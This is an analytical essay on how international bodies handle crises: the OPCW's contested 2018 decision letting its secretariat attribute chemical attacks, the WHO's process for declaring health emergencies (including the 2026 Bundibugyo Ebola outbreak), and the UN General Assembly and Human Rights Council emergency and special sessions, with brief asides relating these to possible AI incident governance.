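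It is less clear which organ may decide who used a chemical weapon. Article VIII leaves judgements about compliance to governments, sitting in the Conference and the Council, while the secretariat reports doubts it has been unable to resolve. Naming the air force that dropped a bomb goes further than reporting a doubt. The supporters can answer that the Conference delegated the task, but the Conference can delegate only functions that fall within the treaty, and whether this one does is the point in dispute. The passage in the annex helps their case because it already requires inspectors to report any kind of evidence of a weapon's origin, but it does not expressly tell them to decide who used the weapon.

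The secretariat had no mandate to attribute attacks before June 2018, as the supporters accepted. In 2015 governments had gone to the Security Council for such a mandate, and the experts who examined the Salisbury poison had treated attribution as outside their role. This earlier practice seems to favour Russia, but it doesn't show that the Conference was unable to grant a mandate itself.

Russia's argument about the Security Council is weaker. The UN Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace and security, which implies that others have some too. A report that names a perpetrator also doesn't require anyone to act, since sanctions or force would need separate decisions. The complaint about the joint mechanism's findings affects only the paragraphs that condemn Syria, not the new mandate.

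Russia also said that the decision created commitments that states had never accepted, but it created few. Syria already had a duty to declare its weapons and never to use them, and the other parties mainly had to help fund a larger budget. A more serious worry behind the complaint is that if the Conference could decide anything "related to" the Convention, two-thirds of the states voting could rewrite the treaty, and the amendment article would have no purpose. The decision's supporters never said what limited the Conference's power to decide.

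On balance, the text supports the decision where it concerns violations by parties, but the secretariat's role is more doubtful. No court has settled the matter. The Conference or the Council can seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice if the UN General Assembly authorises it, but the states that opposed the decision had too few votes to request one, and the majority had no reason to.

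### Paying for the decision, and its results

The dispute continued over funding. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on a 2019 budget that included the cost of the new work. The budget received 27 votes in favour, one short of the 28 it needed, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. In November the Conference, which has an easier voting rule, passed it by 99 to 27. The Conference also rejected a proposal by Russia and China to have a working group review the plans for carrying out the June decision. The review conference that followed ended without an agreed report. Hart had warned before the special session that a majority vote could lead some states to obstruct the organisation's normal work. Some states did so to a degree, but they failed to stop the investigations.

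The secretariat formed an Investigation and Identification Team, which issued its first report in April 2020, 22 months after the special session. The team found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017. Later reports concluded that the same air force had used chlorine in 2018 at Saraqib and at Douma, where 43 people died. A 2024 report concluded that Islamic State had used mustard agent at Marea in 2015.

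In July 2020, after the team's first report, the Executive Council asked Syria to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply. In April 2021, the Conference voted to suspend Syria's rights, including its vote, on a motion that France submitted on behalf of 46 countries. According to the Oman Observer, 87 states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. Newsday (2026) notes that no member had received such a sanction before.

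Article XII expressly allows the Conference to suspend the rights of a party that fails to correct a violation, so the parties needed no special session or broad reading of the treaty to impose the suspension. It was also about as much as they could do within the OPCW, since the Convention forbids them to expel a member.

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor began to cooperate with inspectors. Under the terms of the suspension, Syria would regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed every required measure. The Conference relaxed this condition at its regular session in November 2025. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Executive Council decide on reinstatement, "taking into account any progress made", so Syria did not have to wait for the next annual Conference.

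The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. Qatar had submitted the draft, and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the 2021 suspension as largely symbolic.

By then the new authorities had begun to disclose weapons that the old government had hidden. OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to the state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). These finds confirm the inference in the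 2018 decision, drawn from the attacks, that Syria had never declared its whole arsenal, though they do not by themselves prove who carried out any particular attack.

### The session that dismissed a Director-General

Before 2018, the OPCW had held only three special sessions, apart from its treaty reviews. The most recent was in April 2008, when delegates met at the Executive Council's request and amended a rule of procedure, as the OPCW's *Amendment of Rule 8 of the Rules of Procedure* (2008) shows. The other two were in 2002, and the first of them did not concern a chemical attack.

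The United States wanted to remove the OPCW's first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, and accused him of mismanagement and confrontational behaviour. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention. Iraqi membership could have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while the United States was building its case for war. In March 2002 an American motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council, where it needed two-thirds of all the members. The United States then turned to the Conference, and at a special session on 22 April the parties dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

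As in 2018, states that could not get 28 votes in the Council succeeded in the Conference, because abstentions do not count there. If abstentions had counted, the proposal would have fallen short of two-thirds in three of the four Conference votes below.

| Conference vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour, ignoring abstentions | Share in favour, counting abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
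| April 2002: dismiss the Director-General | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | 49% |
| June 2018: let the secretariat name perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 62% |
| November 2018: pass the budget | 99 | 27 | 18 | 79% | 69% |
| April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |

Bustani's dismissal also raised the question of whether the Conference has an implied power to dismiss a Director-General. Under Article VIII, the Conference appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, but the article does not mention dismissal. It also obliges every party to respect the independence of the secretariat. The Director-General circulates requests for special sessions, and under the 2013 decision on Syria, a report of delay from the Director-General would have obliged the Council to meet. A Director-General who can be voted out at short notice may hesitate to send such a report.

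Bustani challenged his dismissal before the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for the OPCW and many other international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected that argument, set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani compensation. It reasoned that international officials cannot be independent if governments may remove them at will, and that ending a fixed term early requires serious grounds and a fair procedure. By then Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, whom the parties had appointed at the second special session of 2002, had held the post for nearly a year.

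## Disease outbreaks: the World Health Organization's Emergency Committee

The OPCW's members could not agree on whether international staff may judge who used a chemical weapon, but the International Health Regulations explicitly give one official the power to judge outbreaks. Under this binding agreement among 196 states, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". No government can demand or veto that declaration. Directors-General have made nine declarations since the current Regulations took effect in 2007. The fastest came 12 days after the first report of the outbreak, and the slowest nearly a year after.

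WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the regulations. They define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

### What a government must report

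Annex 2 of the Regulations lists four questions a government must ask about a suspicious outbreak on its territory. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO.

Governments must report even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, without working through the questions. This is because these diseases are unusual or unexpected and may have a serious impact, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025). An AI agreement could similarly list incidents that developers must always report. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola,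 the government must always work through the questions. The first list triggers only a report, although some accounts describe it as a list of automatic emergencies. The Director-General would still have to decide whether one case of smallpox was an emergency.

An outbreak in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows how the questions apply. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in the Mongbwalu area (WHO, 2026). On 15 May, laboratories identified it as Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola.

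| Annex 2 question | Evidence on 5 May | Evidence by 16 May |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes: high mortality, with four health workers dead within four days | Yes: 80 suspected deaths |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes: nobody knew the cause | Yes: a rare virus with no approved vaccine or treatment |
| Risk of international spread? | Probably: a busy mining area in a province bordering Uganda and South Sudan | Yes: two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda's capital |
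| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Hard to say without a diagnosis | Probably: governments had restricted travel in earlier Ebola outbreaks |

Two answers were already yes on 5 May, ten days before anyone knew what the disease was. A rule that required a confirmed diagnosis would have delayed the report, because the first 20 samples tested negative. The laboratory in Bunia had used a standard Ebola test that cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus.

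A government must notify WHO within 24 hours, through an office that WHO can reach at any time. This deadline is more precise than the 1986 nuclear convention's "forthwith", but the 24 hours start only once the government has assessed the event. Under another annex, governments must develop the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Neither deadline helps if local doctors don't recognise the danger. The first known patient in Ituri fell ill on 24 April, 11 days before the alert, and other illnesses with similar symptoms were circulating at the time.

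### When the news comes from somebody else

Governments have reasons to keep quiet about an outbreak, since news of it can reduce tourism and exports. The Regulations therefore let WHO use reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists or foreign laboratories. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to send an initial reply and any information it has. WHO may keep its source confidential where there is good reason. Other states must also tell WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, if they detect an imported case. This rule requires the kind of reporting that Sweden did voluntarily after Chernobyl.

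WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a public notice from the Wuhan health authorities about unexplained pneumonia. WHO asked for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January. WHO did not rely on a formal notification in Ituri either. It published its first bulletin on the outbreak while it was still following up with the Congolese and Ugandan authorities about their notifications.

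A government that does report gets some protection. WHO generally may not share its information with all other states until the Director-General has declared an emergency, WHO has confirmed international spread, or control measures look likely to fail. If a government refuses WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, WHO may share what it knows without that government's agreement. These rules give governments a little more reason to report honestly, but WHO cannot enter a country uninvited or punish a late report.

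### The Director-General and the committee

A Director-General who believes that an emergency is under way must consult the government of the affected country. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee what to recommend to states. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. The Director-General makes the final decision.

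The Director-General forms a new Emergency Committee for each event, selecting specialists from a roster. They usually meet by video. Members serve as individual experts, although the affected state can present its case to them, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by that state. Governments cannot force the Director-General to convene the committee, however many request it, and the Regulations set no deadline for convening it.

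A declaration obliges the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". They may cover matters such as screening travellers or isolating patients, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The interim measures that some treaties allow are also temporary but, unlike these recommendations, are binding.

Governments themselves meet much later, if at all. WHO's plenary body, the World Health Assembly, holds a special session at the request of WHO's Executive Board or a majority of members. It didn't hold one on COVID-19 until November 2021, when it agreed to negotiate a separate pandemic agreement. The Executive Board held its special session on the West African Ebola epidemic in January 2015, more than five months after the emergency declaration.

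### How long the nine declarations took

| Emergency | First report | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from report to declaration | Days from first meeting to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | 0 |
| Polio | No single date | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | n/a | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 2 |
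| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 94 | 0 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | 273 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 8 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | 30 |
| Mpox, Central Africa | September 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | About 11 months | 0 |
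| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | The committee met 2 days later |

Which event counts as the "first report" is partly a matter of choice. For Zika, it is Brazil's report of an unusual number of babies with microcephaly (abnormally small heads), because that cluster prompted the declaration. Brazil had reported the spread of the virus months earlier. For the second mpox emergency, the date used is the month scientists first detected a new variant.

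The median delay for the seven outbreaks with an exact first date was 77 days. Excluding the 2018 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, the delays totalled 364 days, and 324 of those days passed before the committee first met or, in 2026, before the Director-General declared an emergency without a meeting. The committee's experts were therefore seldom the main cause of delay. Most of the time passed while WHO was collecting information or before its Director-General decided to convene the committee. An official who can convene a meeting alone doesn't need to find co-sponsors, but may still delay calling one.

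The table also leaves out the outbreaks that the committees considered but WHO never declared emergencies. A committee on MERS, a respiratory disease that spread from Saudi Arabia, met ten times between 2013 and 2015. MERS eventually reached more than 24 countries and killed hundreds of people, mostly through outbreaks in hospitals.

### Two Ebola epidemics

Guinea reported Ebola to WHO in March 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned within days that the outbreak was unusually widespread, and in June it called the epidemic out of control. Director-General Margaret Chan did not convene the committee until August, when four countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The committee took two days to advise a declaration. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

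WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency in June 2014, but internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 suggest they waited because they worried that the affected governments would see a declaration as hostile and stop cooperating. A panel of outside experts that reviewed WHO's response called the delays unjustifiable and recommended an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could raise concern before it was ready to declare a full emergency.

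In eastern Congo the committee met early enough but advised against declaring an emergency three times, in October 2018 and in April and June 2019. In April it said that a declaration would bring "no added benefit", although benefit is not one of the criteria in the Regulations. By the June meeting more than 1,400 people had died and Ebola had reached Uganda, but the committee judged that the risk of wider international spread was low and that a declaration could do serious damage to Congo's economy. On 14 July the authorities confirmed a case in Goma, a large city with an international airport, and three days later the committee advised declaring an emergency.

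The practical argument for the refusals was that WHO and the Congolese government were already fighting the outbreak with an effective vaccine, and a declaration might have led neighbouring states to close their borders, which would have slowed supplies and pushed travellers onto unmonitored routes. But under the definition, an emergency depends on whether the event meets certain conditions, not on whether a declaration would help. A case had already crossed a border by June, so the condition on international spread seems to have been met.

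The Regulations may have led the committee to mix the two questions. Because a declaration obliges the Director-General to issue recommendations, experts who think no recommendation would help have a reason to advise against declaring. The Director-General must also consider "the risk of interference with international traffic", so weighing the effect on trade had some legal basis. The committee would have been under less pressure if the trigger had only established the facts and the decision about what to do had been separate.

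### COVID-19 and the limits of a declaration

When the committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were almost evenly divided. Those who opposed declaring an emergency thought there was too little information and too few cases outside China. Some also objected to having only two options, a full emergency or none. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again a week later, there were 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries. It advised a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day.

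Some critics blame the delay on deference towards China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. But the panel found that many governments did little in February, even though WHO had by then issued the strongest warning available under the Regulations. Declaring the emergency eight days earlier might have helped, but probably not much if governments had waited as long to act.

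Many people remember the alarm as coming on 11 March 2020, when Tedros first described the outbreak as a pandemic. The word then had no legal meaning in the Regulations, and using it gave WHO no additional powers, but it seems to have got more attention than the formal declaration six weeks earlier.

### H1N1 and the charge of overreaction

In 2009 WHO faced the opposite complaint, that it had overreacted. Chan declared an emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus 13 days after Mexico's first report, when laboratories had found it in only a few countries. In June WHO declared a pandemic, which triggered several governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The disease turned out to be mild for most patients, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

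In 2010 a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and of failing to guard against drug companies' influence. Journalists writing in the *British Medical Journal* found that some of WHO's influenza advisers had financial ties to manufacturers. WHO had kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, ostensibly to protect them from pressure, so outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. WHO has since published the names.

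The April declaration is a poor example of a false alarm. A new influenza virus was spreading between countries, some previously healthy young adults had died, and nobody could yet estimate how lethal it was. The death toll later proved comparable to that of a seasonal epidemic, but the victims were younger, so more years of life were lost. The criticism applies more strongly to the June announcement, which WHO made under separate influenza guidelines that emphasised how far the virus had spread rather than how severe it was. Governments had tied costly contracts to that announcement, so it triggered purchases regardless of how dangerous the disease had turned out to be.

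### Consistency and judgement

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen et al., 2020) examined 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks to see which of the three parts of the legal definition each committee had relied on: whether the event was extraordinary, whether it threatened other states through international spread, and whether it might need a coordinated response. It found that the committees often interpreted these criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and did not explain which ones an outbreak had met. The statements are summaries, so the members may have reasoned more carefully in private, but governments and doctors can see only the published reasons.

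Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika. They found that the more severe outbreaks were not declared emergencies sooner, and suggested that WHO and governments responded faster when Americans were infected and when the crisis did not coincide with holidays. Three outbreaks are too few to establish either pattern, and other explanations are possible. H1N1, for instance, appeared in countries with good laboratories, which would have sped up detection whatever the patients' nationality.

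Critics conclude from this record that decisions about emergencies are political. WHO's defenders can reply that the criteria require prediction. An event qualifies if it poses a "risk" and may "potentially" need a joint response, and nobody can measure either in the first weeks. When WHO made its Zika declaration in February 2016, scientists suspected, but had not established, that the virus was causing birth defects in Brazil. WHO did not report a scientific consensus on the link until April. Waiting for proof would have delayed the declaration by two months, during which health services could warn pregnant women.

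The reply is convincing for disagreements about how a disease will behave. In January 2020, equally competent experts could reach different conclusions about a virus they had known of for three weeks. The reply is much less convincing for the refusals of 2019, when the main facts about Ebola were well known and the committee based its decision on what a declaration would achieve. Nor does it excuse a Director-General who delays convening the experts for fear of offending a government, as WHO's documents suggest happened in 2014. Thin evidence is a reason to consult experts early, even if they cannot reach a conclusion at first.

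Letting a single official decide can also prevent deadlock. In July 2022 the mpox committee split nine to six against declaring an emergency, but Tedros declared one anyway. A rule requiring a majority of the committee would have prevented the declaration. The disease had by then reached 75 countries but caused few deaths outside Africa, so there was a reasonable case on both sides.

### The 2024 amendments

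The World Health Assembly adopted a large set of amendments on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The best known creates a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an event must already be an emergency of international concern caused by a communicable disease. The disease must be spreading widely across several states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The event must also require rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society. Because a high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed.

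WHO describes the new category as its highest level of alert, but it adds little to the Director-General's powers. In the articles on sharing information, helping states and issuing recommendations, the amendments mostly insert "including a pandemic emergency" after the existing term, so the same rules apply to both levels. Its practical effect will probably depend on whether governments write the new term into their own emergency laws and vaccine contracts.

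The amendments also did not create the intermediate alert that the Ebola panel had wanted. WHO now has two levels for the gravest events but still has no formal step below an emergency, a problem some committee members raised in January 2020.

Under the amendments, a government that is unsure whether it must notify an event also "should" consult WHO, where the old text said "may". If a government turns down help with a serious outbreak, WHO "should" share its information with other states, which was previously left to its discretion. Each state must name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations. WHO must help states get fair access to vaccines and other products in an emergency. A new committee of all the parties is to meet at least every two years to oversee implementation.

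Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time, so the Assembly did not have to wait for almost 200 ratifications. Most states had ten months to object, and eleven of the 196 parties did, according to New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper. They included the United States, which objected to what it saw as interference with national control of health policy. Italy and Israel also announced that they would reject the changes. The earlier version of the Regulations remains in force for states that rejected the amendments, and they can withdraw their rejections at any time. The US objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which still defines WHO's recommendations as advice and does not let WHO order a lockdown or close a border.

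### The 2026 declaration

The Ituri outbreak was the first emergency under the amended Regulations and the first that the Director-General declared before convening the committee. Tedros consulted the Congolese and Ugandan governments and announced the decision on 17 May, two days after laboratories identified the virus (a WHO bulletin dates the determination to 16 May). WHO's statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), said the event was not a pandemic emergency.

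Tedros relied on the paragraph of Article 12 that covers cases where the Director-General and the affected governments agree. That paragraph mentions the committee only as a source of advice on recommendations. But a later paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider before making a determination. The two paragraphs are consistent if the Director-General must consider only advice that already exists, which seems to be how WHO read them. The question mattered little in practice in this case, because the committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

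In giving his reasons, Tedros treated missing information as part of the danger, whereas in January 2020 some members of the committee had treated it as a reason to wait. WHO had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases in Congo and two in Uganda, and it admitted that it did not know how many people had the disease or how far it had spread. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, clusters of deaths were appearing across the province, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent connection with each other. WHO inferred that the outbreak could be much larger than the confirmed cases suggested.

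Later figures supported the decision. WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reports that confirmed cases in Congo rose from 33 to 105 between 18 and 24 May, but warns that the numbers need cautious interpretation. Some of the rise may reflect more testing rather than more infections. Even so, waiting for a clear count would have delayed the Director-General's decision while the epidemic was growing.

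The temporary recommendations followed on 22 May, five days after the declaration. WHO asked Congo and Uganda to screen departing travellers and to prevent patients and their contacts from travelling abroad except for medical evacuation. It did not recommend that other countries suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers. It asked all states to report every quarter on what they had done.

Such recommendations lapse after three months, so WHO had to review them by late August. The committee met on 18 August, and Tedros kept the emergency in place but again found that it was not a pandemic emergency (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). In November, after another committee meeting, WHO (2026) updated the recommendations and called for better security and faster research.

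An expiry date on emergency recommendations guarantees that they will be reviewed, but not that they will end. WHO's polio committee held its 45th meeting on 14 May 2026, twelve years after the original declaration (*Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). Under the Regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is determined, which for polio was in May 2015. WHO has kept extending its polio recommendations anyway. Governments have largely accepted this, perhaps because they want to finish eradicating the disease, but it shows that a time limit works only if somebody is prepared to enforce it.

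## War and human rights crises: emergency and special sessions at the United Nations

The fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council keep representatives in New York and can meet within hours of an invasion, but agreeing on a response is harder. A decision on substance needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. If one of the five is at war, or is protecting an ally that is, the Council can usually do little more than talk. Governments have therefore taken many crises to larger UN bodies, which have no veto but also much less power.

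### A way round the veto

In September 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed two Security Council resolutions on the Korean War. On 3 November the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, responded by passing the Uniting for Peace resolution, with 52 votes in favour, 5 against and 2 abstentions. The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly must then consider the matter immediately and may recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

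If the General Assembly is not sitting, nine Security Council members or a majority of UN members (now 97 of 193) can call it into an emergency special session. Under the Assembly's *Uniting for peace* resolution, it "may meet" within 24 hours of the request, so the 24-hour rule permits a fast session but does not guarantee one. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) counts eleven such sessions up to August 2024, seven requested by the Council and four by a majority of members.

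A permanent member cannot veto the Council's request to call the Assembly, because under the UN Charter any nine votes are enough to decide "procedural matters". The request counts as procedural because it settles only where governments will discuss the crisis and obliges no one to act. Britain and France voted against the request over the Suez crisis in 1956, and the Soviet Union against those over Hungary in 1956 and Afghanistan in 1980, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace* (2013). All three requests passed. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, both have a veto, so this procedure could also matter after a serious AI incident.

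### Six days in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Albania and the United States drafted a Security Council resolution deploring the invasion. When Russia vetoed it, they proposed convening the General Assembly instead.

| Date | Event | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Russia vetoes the Council's draft resolution | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 27 February | The Council calls an emergency special session | 11 | 1 | 3 |
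| 28 February | The Assembly's session opens | | | |
| 1 March | The debate continues | | | |
| 2 March | The Assembly demands that Russia withdraw | 141 | 5 | 35 |

The Council's members voted the same way on both days, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. Russia's vote defeated the draft on Friday but could not block Sunday's request for an emergency special session, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. The Council had not made such a request since 1982.

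The Assembly's resolution deplored Russia's aggression and demanded an immediate, complete and unconditional withdrawal. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria joined Russia in voting against it. Russia ignored the demand, which the Assembly had no means of enforcing. As United Nations University explains, Uniting for Peace gives the Assembly a procedure for using the powers it already has under the Charter. On matters of war, the Assembly can only make recommendations. The resolution did not recommend sanctions or force, and the governments that imposed sanctions had started before the vote and did not need the Assembly's permission. The resolution's main effect was probably diplomatic, since 141 governments voted for it and Russia could not easily present the opposition as purely Western.

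The Assembly could do more where it had its own authority. It elects the members of the UN Human Rights Council and can suspend one by a two-thirds majority of those voting. On 7 April, at the same emergency session, it suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24. Another 58 states abstained, but abstentions did not count, as at the OPCW.

### Suez and Hungary

The first two emergency special sessions, both in November 1956, had different results. After Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, the Assembly called on them to withdraw and created the first UN peacekeeping force, and all three countries withdrew. Days later the Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Hungary and asked for an investigation, but the troops stayed.

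The two sessions used the same procedure within a week of each other, so something else must explain their different results. The United States was putting heavy financial pressure on Britain, and Egypt agreed to let the peacekeepers in. No government was prepared to put comparable pressure on the Soviet Union. The Assembly's resolutions on Suez seem to have helped because they provided an orderly means of retreat for governments that already had strong reasons to withdraw.

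The Assembly also kept an existing operation going in 1960, when it reaffirmed the mandate of the UN force in the Congo after a Soviet veto. The question of how the Assembly can respond when a veto blocks a mission has come up again because a veto ended the UN mission in Western Sahara after 35 years. *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston, 2026) finds three ways for the Assembly to respond, based on earlier practice.

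### Vetoes that led to no emergency session

The General Assembly holds an emergency session after a veto only if the Security Council or a majority of UN members requests one. Nobody invoked Uniting for Peace over Syria after 2011, despite repeated vetoes. The Assembly used its ordinary meetings to create the body that helps prosecute crimes committed there. Political alignments also affect who asks for a session. Security Council Report found that all the requests from a majority of members had concerned situations awkward for France, Britain or the United States, while most of the Council's requests had followed Soviet vetoes.

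In April 2022 the Assembly added an automatic trigger, the "veto initiative", which requires its president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the situation. On 1 October 2026, for example, the Assembly debated China and Russia's veto of an American-backed panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports. The Assembly does not have to adopt anything after the debate.

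### The emergency session that never closed

In March 1997 the United States vetoed two draft resolutions on Israeli settlement building in East Jerusalem. On 31 March Qatar requested an emergency special session on behalf of the Arab states. The session opened on 24 April, after a majority of UN members had agreed. Gathering that majority took more than three weeks, whereas the session on Ukraine opened the day after the Security Council voted to call it.

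The Assembly has never closed the 1997 session, only adjourned it "temporarily", and member states can ask to resume it at any time without waiting for a new veto. The Assembly first used this arrangement in 1980, for an earlier session on Palestine, and has used it again for the session on Ukraine.

In December 2003 the resumed session asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the West Bank. The court first considered whether a six-year-old emergency session could properly make the request, and found nothing improper in resuming one, even during the Assembly's regular session. In 2004 it held that the wall was unlawful where it ran through occupied territory, but Israel kept building. The emergency session later created a register of damage caused by the wall. In December 2023 it voted 153 to 10, with 23 abstentions, to demand a ceasefire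 in Gaza, and in May 2024 it gave Palestine additional rights to take part in the Assembly's work.

Uniting for Peace dates from a time when the Assembly met from mid-September to mid-December and then adjourned for nine months, so a fast way to recall it was essential. Today the Assembly meets throughout the year and could take up most of these matters as ordinary business, so the main attractions of an emergency session are publicity and convenience. Supporters of the session on Palestine, for example, had to assemble a majority to open it only once. The drawback is that the word "emergency" no longer indicates how urgent a meeting is, much as with WHO's twelve-year polio emergency.

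### Sixteen signatures in Geneva

The Human Rights Council, which the Assembly created in 2006, has 47 member states and meets in Geneva. It normally holds three regular sessions a year. Any member can call a special session with the support of a third of the members, or 16 states.

Convening a special session usually takes days. Protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025, and on 8 January the government responded with much more violence and shut down most internet and telephone services. The authorities acknowledged more than 3,000 deaths, and some civil society groups estimated tens of thousands. Iceland and four other countries requested a special session in a letter dated 19 January, and it opened on 23 January, according to Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 39th Special Session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council to Hold Special Session* (2026)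 lists 21 members in support. Another 30 observer states backed the request, but they do not count towards the 16 members required.

Iran called the session a "pressure tool", and China said the unrest was an internal matter, but the Council adopted a resolution by 25 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. The resolution extended the work of an existing fact-finding mission and called for independent investigations (UN Geneva, 2026).

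### Which crises get a session

By 5 December 2026 the Human Rights Council had held 39 special sessions. The counts below combine lists from UN Geneva and Norway's *Special Sessions of the Human Rights Council* with the entry for the 38th session in ISHR's *Calendar HRC 2026*.

| Subject | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and the Palestinian territories, including the 2006 Lebanon war | 9 | 23% |
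| Syria | 5 | 13% |
| Sudan | 4 | 10% |
| Myanmar | 3 | 8% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 2 | 5% |
| Iran | 2 | 5% |
| Twelve other situations, one session each | 12 | 31% |
| World food and financial crises | 2 | 5% |

A 40th session, on the Rohingya and other minorities in Myanmar, is due to open on 7 December. Pakistan requested it on 3 December, and 25 members had signed the request by the next day, according to Anadolu's *UN Human Rights Council to hold special session on Rohingya* (2026).

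Critics see the figure for Israel as evidence of selective targeting. *UN rights council calls 9th urgent session on Israel* (2021), by UN Watch, an advocacy group that often defends Israel at the UN, counted nine sessions on Israel among the first 30. It calculated that these made up more than 35 per cent of the sessions that criticised a country, and complained that none had condemned Hamas. The Council's early years support the charge. Six of its first twelve special sessions, including the first three, concerned Israel, while one concerned Darfur, where hundreds of thousands of people had died. The Council never held a special session on the later war in Yemen, although it appointed experts at a regular session to investigate it.

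The convening threshold may explain part of this pattern. A bloc with 16 seats can call a session on its own. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation has backed many of the sessions on Israel, and its members have often held about 16 seats. Other groups can call sessions too, as the European-led request on Iran shows.

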